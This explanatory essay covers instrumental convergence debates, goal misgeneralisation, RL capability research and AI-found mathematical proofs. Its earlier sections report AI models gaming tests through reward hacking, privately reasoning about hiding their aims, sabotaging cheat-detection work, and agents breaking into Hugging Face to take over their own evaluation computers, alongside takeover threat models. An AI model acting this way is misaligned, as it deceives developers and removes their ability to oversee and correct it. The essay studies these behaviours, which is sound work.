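The biases can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three actions with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. The biases also don't clearly favour survival, because a powerful new agent that keeps operating may make the future less predictable. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence at best weakly supports the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

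Gallow also proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is compatible with the three-in-four result because, in the four-outcome example, each outcome has an even chance of beating any other, but three of the four plans begin with staying switched on. In an online reply to readers, Gallow accepts that having more plans begin with an early choice makes Sia more likely to make it. But such a choice also leaves more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to make it, and Gallow does not know which effect would be stronger in a given case.

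In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank and fewer still want to rule the world, because people also care about fairness and each other. A catastrophe requires an agent that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals. Thorstad finds nothing in the theorem to show that agents would accept this.

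Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes. Suppose that instead of switching off, the agent enters a "Dreamland" it can never leave, where it can spend its time in any of nine harmless ways, such as counting sheep or counting goats. Nine of the 12 outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning that predicted the agent would stay in operation three times in four, it would now choose Dreamland three times in four. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to retire a dangerous agent. But if a sensible agent would see the nine outcomes as much the same, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do.

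Both philosophers doubt that we can learn much about trained systems from random goals. Thorstad imagines someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Most ways of rearranging that person's values across all the possible crimes would favour some crime, but the person's upbringing makes such rearranged values very unlikely. Turner and colleagues concede a similar point, because developers usually try to specify a good reward.

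Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, since owning a laboratory would help with some goals and owning a newspaper with others. But if one option would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, no other option could serve its goals better, whatever they were. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about weaker ones. This answers the objection that goals are not random, because the conclusion holds for every goal when an option gives the agent absolute power. It does not fully answer Thorstad, because an agent that wanted people to stay in charge would count taking control from them as a loss.

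Philosophers have also challenged other parts of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the claim that a rational agent must protect its current goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For example, buying a lottery ticket slightly raises the chance of becoming rich, but it is not obvious that someone who wants to be rich should buy one.

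### The agent that ran past the coin

Whether an agent would accept harm to people depends on the goals it ends up with, which may differ from the goals its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this difference with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers gave an agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

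They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. This case differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

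The agent still picked up some coins because they were in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. An agent that could not see the coin would have got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding traps.

Langosco and colleagues also made the wall passable to test whether the agent had learned to run right or to reach the wall. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. So two parts of the same system had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

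Another of their experiments connects the two routes to unassigned goals. An agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It had first collected keys to open chests but came to pursue them for their own sake.

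Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, explained in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* why reward does not settle a system's goals. Reward only determines how strongly training reinforces what the model just did. The model need not represent the reward, let alone aim for it. When the coin is at the end of every level, "get the coin" and "run right" always earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other.

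The goal the agent learns then depends on what is easier for the network. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In a separate test, they trained an agent to go to a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had not rewarded colour over shape.

More varied training helps a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to teach the agent to find it anywhere. Thorstad adds that these were very simple systems, whereas any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. But a model can understand a goal without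 pursuing it, and developers can vary only the features they think of. Some features are also hard to vary. In a language model's RL training, for example, something always scores the result.

### When a model learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model and, in one version, trained it on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early with the code that normally signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

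The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned privately about seeming well behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

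The researchers found that adding a single line to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. They called this "inoculation prompting". It fits the earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code makes it malicious only when nobody asked for insecure code. A model that cheats with permission is less likely to act like a dishonest character elsewhere.

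This is strong evidence that the reward does not determine which goals a model learns, since both versions earned reward by the same cheating but behaved very differently elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how often such misbehaviour arises in practice, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that made cheating easy.

In a later Anthropic experiment, cheating spread much less to other behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how, in August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. They called it "Hacker Opus". It cheated inventively on tests but was no worse than the ordinary model when no hacking or grading was involved. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet, but it could do both when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made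 the grader clearly visible.

Astral Codex Ten calls this potentially very good news, and suggests that the model may treat cheating as part of its training rather than as a sign of bad character. If so, the cause resembles inoculation prompting, except that nobody had to supply the instruction. But a visible grader was enough to override the model's refusals, so its developers would need to know which ordinary situations it mistakes for tests.

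### Training for a high score

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RL from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks a desire for high scores could lead AI systems to take control from people. He made the argument in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, published with an introduction as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Developers want models that help people, but they can only reward work that scores well. Helping people and scoring well usually go together, but when they conflict, training favours the score. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares this to a pupil who gets the answers to a test instead of learning the subject.

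Punishing models for cheating is not a reliable fix, because it can teach them to cheat more cleverly. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores 0, and detected cheating scores −1. An honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time, so it averages 0.4. A crude cheat that is caught nine times out of ten averages −0.8. A subtle cheat that is caught one time in five averages 0.6, more than honest work. Training then removes the crude cheating and strengthens the subtle kind. Better detection would help, but detection gets harder as the work becomes harder for people to follow. Christiano told reporters that training on human feedback "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

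Christiano's claim that models want high scores is compatible with Turner's point that training on a reward need not make a system want the reward, because Turner's point leaves open which goal a system will learn. An agent that plays one video game can do well by running to the right, without any concept of a score. A language model trains on a lot of text about how grading works, and on thousands of tasks with little in common except that each has a grader. For such a model, "do whatever scores well" may be the simplest rule that covers all the tasks. Hacker Opus behaved much as though it had learned that rule.

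Wanting a high score can lead a model to seek control as an instrumental goal, because it gives the model a reason to influence whatever awards the score and to stop people from correcting the score or switching the model off. Christiano's main example is an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. In his view, this differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

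Those missing elements are large, and they correspond closely to Thorstad's question about how far an agent would go. A model can cheat on a test for a short-term gain without having any goal that extends beyond the test. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and puts it at about 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

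### Whether greater intelligence would bring better goals

A more intelligent model would better understand that people want real help and not just high scores. Whether it would also want to give real help depends partly on whether Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true. The thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Gallow's examples of possible goals for a superintelligence include calculating the digits of pi and putting the Nike logo on the moon. The thesis does not address whether a system's goals become more consistent as it becomes more capable.

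One objection is that a mind intelligent enough to understand why a goal is harmful or pointless would give it up. Some philosophers think that recognising something as good gives any rational being a reason to pursue it. Thorstad argues more modestly that even an imperfect ability to learn morality would be enough for a superintelligence to see that disempowering humanity is wrong. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

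The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A swindler needs to know what his victims care about, and knowing it better makes him more dangerous. Learning more can change people's goals, as when someone gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, but the visit has this effect because the person already cared about animals. Without such a concern, the same knowledge might change nothing. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew the right thing to say, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do when harmful behaviour raised its score.

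The objection is stronger as a prediction about language models than as a claim about all possible minds. These models learn human concepts and values from the same text, so their goals are unlikely to be as arbitrary as calculating the digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training will produce. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the version trained without permission to cheat was far more likely to sabotage its developers' work than the version trained with permission, although both had learned from the same human writing about right and wrong.

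## Does trial-and-error training add abilities that human data did not contain?

Trial-and-error training does add new abilities in board games. Programs that learned Go purely by playing against themselves became far stronger than any person and found moves that no one had taught them. Researchers disagree about language models, which learn from human text before trial-and-error training starts. A model that solves a new problem after this training might already have been able to solve it occasionally beforehand.

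### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves in the board game Go, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

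The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted the player's next move 60.4% of the time, a record at the time, and predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known.

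The 100–0 result exaggerates the disadvantage of learning from people, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, worth about 1,200 rating points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared the new design and learning method but started from human games and used some human-designed features.

| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3,739 |
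| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. Master, whose training started from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online before losing 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Starting from human games therefore did not keep Master at human level, though it may have made the program somewhat weaker.

AlphaGo Zero could find moves that its own network considered unlikely, because it ran 1,600 simulations before each move. At each point, the search tried the move a with the highest value of

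$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. Suppose that after 1,600 tries the search has tried the network's favourite, with a probability of 60%, 1,500 times. The second term is then 0.016c for the favourite and 0.4c for an untried move with a probability of 1%. The search will try the neglected move unless the favourite's results are much better. If the neglected move does well, the search chooses it more often, and the network then trains to match the search's choices.

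Go has exact rules, so a program can simulate the result of any move, determine who won, and practice without limit. When the program plays itself, one side wins every game, so there is always a success to learn from. A doctor cannot simulate a patient exactly or treat the same patient a million times. Silver and Sutton, who want AI to learn mainly from experience, acknowledge that the older game-playing methods did not carry over from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

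### Proofs as a game

Mathematics also has exact rules, and if a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step with certainty. But mathematics has no opponent and no single starting position, so a program needs a large supply of problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into around 80 million formal ones. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

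Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more. It used a search similar to AlphaGo Zero's and learned from the attempts that the proof checker Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days for each, and people had first translated the problems into Lean. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored in the silver-medal range, below the best contestants.

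By the end of its trial-and-error training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. This is good evidence that practice added ability beyond what AlphaProof had learned by copying proofs. It is weaker evidence that practice added abilities that human data did not contain, because AlphaProof had also pretrained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and the Olympiad problems use concepts that mathematicians already know.

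### Many attempts by the base model

Language models usually go through RL without a search of this kind. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

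$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 2% of problems with one attempt and 99.4% with 256. Suppose that after RL it has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. It now solves 45% with one attempt but can never solve more than 50%, and the base model overtakes it after about 35 attempts. In this example, RL makes the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but reduces the number of problems it can solve with many attempts.

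The real results showed the same pattern, but less strongly. These are the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 within its allotted attempts. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems solved. For nearly all the problems they checked, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They found similar patterns in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

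The results are stronger evidence that RL added few abilities than that it removed any. Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods on the 821 problems, and three of them scored slightly above the base model when each model had 256 attempts per problem. The models were small by today's standards, and their RL training was brief.

More recent work has found the same effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model solved after RL but not before, when it always chose its most probable answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts and found that RL made correct answers much easier to obtain. The base model had nearly caught up by 256 attempts, as expected for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as a singer's birthplace.

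In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the answer, or both, then trained them on harder puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50–60% accuracy. Models that knew both learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

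Even if RL never took a model beyond its base model, the base model could still go beyond people. Suppose it writes a valid proof of an open conjecture once in 1,000 attempts, and a proof checker identifies it. RL that raised the success rate to nine in ten would only make that ability more reliable, but the ability would already exceed anything in the human data.

### Evidence that RL can do more

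The best-known reply is the 2025 paper *ProRL*. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), *ProRL* argued that earlier studies had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped training too soon. It also argued that RL can find solutions that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training. The survey describes the question as unresolved.

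Longer training alone isn't enough to add new abilities, since the base model's advantage in Yue and colleagues' experiment grew with more training steps. The choice of task also seems to matter. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that needed between two and ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

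On problems of the familiar length, RL improved the first attempt but not the score after 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised the score after 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points, both on those problems and on even longer ones. RL on much harder problems worked less well. The lack of gain after 128 attempts on familiar problems could explain why studies of standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, found that RL expanded abilities so little.

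*KARL* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model. It used repeated rounds of RL to train an agent that searches for information, and compared the agent's best score in a given number of attempts with its base model's. After three rounds, the agent did better with two attempts than the base model did with 16. But 16 attempts is a small number for testing whether the base model can catch up. In the imaginary example above, the base model was still well behind at 16 attempts and caught up only at about 35.

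In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) gave the base model many more attempts. They pretrained a small model on a made-up language whose rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it was rewarded only if that letter was right. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to write out all the ordinary steps on harder problems.

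On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved problems from both groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example turning "bae" straight into "a", which no pretraining example had done. The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they knew these shortcuts were valid. The shortcuts became more common than ordinary steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, which fits the argument that such changes don't show up in short RL runs.

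The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logic circuits. They taught it single steps before applying RL. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of these with 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model also correctly used a kind of shortcut that RL had never required, on seven of the nine circuits where the researchers looked for it.

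Of these results, this one most strongly supports the view that RL can build new methods, but the models' answers were limited in length. The starting models knew the ordinary steps and might have solved more of the hard problems with longer answers. RL found a shorter way to do something the models could already partly do, much as mathematicians turn a long argument into a lemma they can reuse.

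### When no attempt succeeds

RL needs at least one success to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why, using the weight that an attempt with score r receives when training compares it with its group's average, as DeepSeek does:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

r̄ is the average score, σ measures how much the scores vary, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, each score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even if many steps were nearly right.

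A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If its success rate is 1 in 10,000, that chance is below 0.1%. Language models assign some probability to almost every possible answer, so success is seldom impossible in principle, but it may be too rare for training ever to find.

One solution is to start with easier problems. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the long task 36% of the time. RL has only made known steps more reliable, but the model can now complete a task that was practically out of reach. AlphaProof similarly generated variations of its hardest problems, including simpler ones, and practised on them. This raised its success rate on past Olympiad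 problems from 44% to 58%, but used about a thousand times as much computation per problem as search alone.

Practising skills separately may not teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had learned two mathematical skills through RL usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 58% to 78%. This is average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

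Search is another solution, because it can make extra attempts at moves that the model would rarely choose. A developer can also reward intermediate steps. If a task has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts, but it gets the first step right once in ten. Rewarding steps requires a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that checking the steps also reduced reward hacking.

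Developers can also give a model correct solutions that it rarely or never finds itself. Cai and colleagues trained five models on a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher model and then used RL. With 256 attempts per problem, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more problems than their base models, while ordinary RL left the average almost unchanged. But some of the new methods probably came from the teacher, so the gain is not evidence that the models discovered them by trial and error.

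### An experiment to separate the two

If RL only sharpens existing abilities, the base model should match the trained model when given enough attempts, and it should solve problems with the same methods. If RL creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even then and use methods that do not appear in the base model's attempts. A fair test would need to control everything the base model had learned, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did, and also let the base model write long solutions.

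Such a test would also need far more attempts. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. Ruling out a chance of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million failures, which is feasible for a small model with an automatic checker. The base model should get at least as many attempts as RL used in training.

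Researchers could then leave one method, such as proof by contradiction, out of pretraining but keep the simpler steps that make it up. They would apply RL to problems that are practically impossible without that method and record when the model first used it. A second copy of the model would train only on its own successful attempts. When Abdulsalam and colleagues tried this, that copy improved sooner but then stalled, partly because it learned the invalid steps in its successful answers along with the valid ones.

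A third copy would be pretrained on data that also lacks the simpler steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that shortcuts emerged reliably only when pretraining had included chains of ordinary reductions. If the missing method appeared in the first copy but not the third, RL would have built a new method from steps in the data. If it appeared in both, RL would have produced the steps too, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves.

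## Have AI systems found ideas that people did not have?

AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026, so they have found results that nobody had. It is harder to tell whether the ideas behind those results were also new, because a model might prove an old conjecture with a known technique that nobody had thought to try on it. A workable test is to call an idea new if experts cannot trace the method to existing work.

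The second half of this test is strict, because experts can also trace part of almost any human discovery to earlier work. Kepler's ellipses came from Greek geometry, and Einstein wrote general relativity using geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in the 1850s. A proof can also pass for the wrong reason, if nobody understands it well enough to trace its ideas.

### The Riemann hypothesis

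Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's errors stay small even for numbers far too large to check. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which assigns a number to each point on a plane. He thought that every point where the function is zero lies on a single vertical line, apart from a family of points that mathematicians can easily list.

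On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated several times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as five zeros, there are at most 20 solutions. Stepanov counted the repeats with a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers.

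The new proof replaces that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Accounts differ slightly on who found the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the whole step, which Alpöge expects will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Both report that Alpöge steered the work and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The project took about six weeks.

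The plan can therefore be traced to Stepanov, but the chain of lifts may be a new idea. Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his explanation of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". His attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein checked a 76,000-line Lean version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). That version is over 200 times shorter than the original and should make the sources easier to look for.

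### A proof small enough to follow

An earlier result about the same function is much easier to trace. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least half of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous record of a little over 40%.

In simplified form, the argument puts the zeros from one stretch of the plane into a matrix, a square table of numbers. Every such matrix has a list of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, some positive and some negative. A zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also adds at most one. If k zeros out of 100 are on the line, the number of positive eigenvalues is therefore at most

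$$k + \frac{100-k}{2} = 50 + \frac{k}{2}$$

A well-known formula connects the zeros to the prime numbers. It allows a mathematician to calculate the sum of the eigenvalues, and the sum of their squares, without knowing where the zeros are. Those two sums set a minimum for p, the number of positive eigenvalues λ:

$$p \ge \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2}$$

Suppose the eigenvalues add up to 100 and their squares add up to 133. If only a few large eigenvalues made up the 100, their squares would add up to far more than 133, so at least 75 of the eigenvalues must be positive. Then 50 + k/2 is at least 75, which means at least 50 of the 100 zeros are on the line.

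People already had all these ideas. The theorem about positive and negative eigenvalues is from the 19th century, and number theorists had studied the spacing between pairs of zeros since the 1970s. Using the eigenvalue theorem to join the two halves seems to be new. The result resembles the treatment that combines two doctors' separate facts about a drug and a tumour, except that here many experts knew both facts and had not combined them. Anthropic describes it as extending mathematicians' ideas "in new and sometimes surprising ways", and Scientific American reports that outside mathematicians were impressed.

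There is an unusually detailed record of who did what. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), names Claude as the author of the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, as the person who posed the problem and guided the investigation. Sumner had asked for a proof of the full hypothesis. The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* shows that one of Claude's sub-agents received its instructions at 21:29 and wrote out the whole argument at 23:48. It then ranked the ways the argument could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The agent coordinating the work also expected the argument to be wrong. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, later studied the result and put it in context.

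### Who had the method for Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that it can, provided a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working in a personal capacity, posted papers on similar breakdowns in fluid equations.

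Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work before its publication. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI does say it applied its model to the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

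Even if OpenAI's account is right, this case is weak evidence that AI had an idea people lacked, because Buckmaster and Alpöge reached closely related results at the same time. But Buckmaster was using an AI coding tool, so their work does not show what people could have done without AI. News that a problem has been solved also helps others decide whether to attempt it.

The method is also hard to trace because the written paper may describe a different proof from the one a computer checked in Lean. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

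### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 families of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt, and used an average of about three hours of computing per solution. So it made publishable progress on roughly one problem in 11.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, a computer has to colour the points of a network. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. If some colouring satisfies every rule, the computer can easily find it by choosing a colour for one point and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that when some rules have to be broken, no efficient method can reliably distinguish a network where 99% of the rules can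 be satisfied from one where only 1% can, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is actually easy.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by her husband and fellow complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, reports her saying that the AI's proof uses a completely new construction. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to passing the test for a new idea, because Moshkovitz, who could not trace the method, knew the earlier attempts intimately. But this is one expert's early judgement, and other specialists may yet find a precedent.

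An OpenAI model had settled another old question in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among N points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs because some distances occur in many directions. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, four along its row and column and eight at positions such as 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances one unit. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could not grow much faster than N. The model found a grid-like structure in which the number grows faster than he thought possible, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) and the Mathematical Association of America describe.

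The starting point came from Erdős himself, but most mathematicians who had looked at the problem believed the conjecture was true and had tried to prove it, so a majority vote among them would have given the wrong answer. The model therefore did more than the low-temperature chess models, which averaged away their sources' mistakes.

In November a model from Anthropic, running in a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. David Turturean developed the system, gave it the problem and checked its work. The system found a full proof on the third day. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) traces much of the method to Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The key new step was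 an inequality that the AI derived by pairing up strings of zeros and ones. Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

People chose the problems in all these cases, and sometimes choosing the problem was most of what had been missing. In August OpenAI's model solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of computation. For one of them, it constructed a non-sofic group. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on sale then did the same in ordinary chats. Noam Brown of OpenAI said at the time that the model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge).

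### Research without a proof checker

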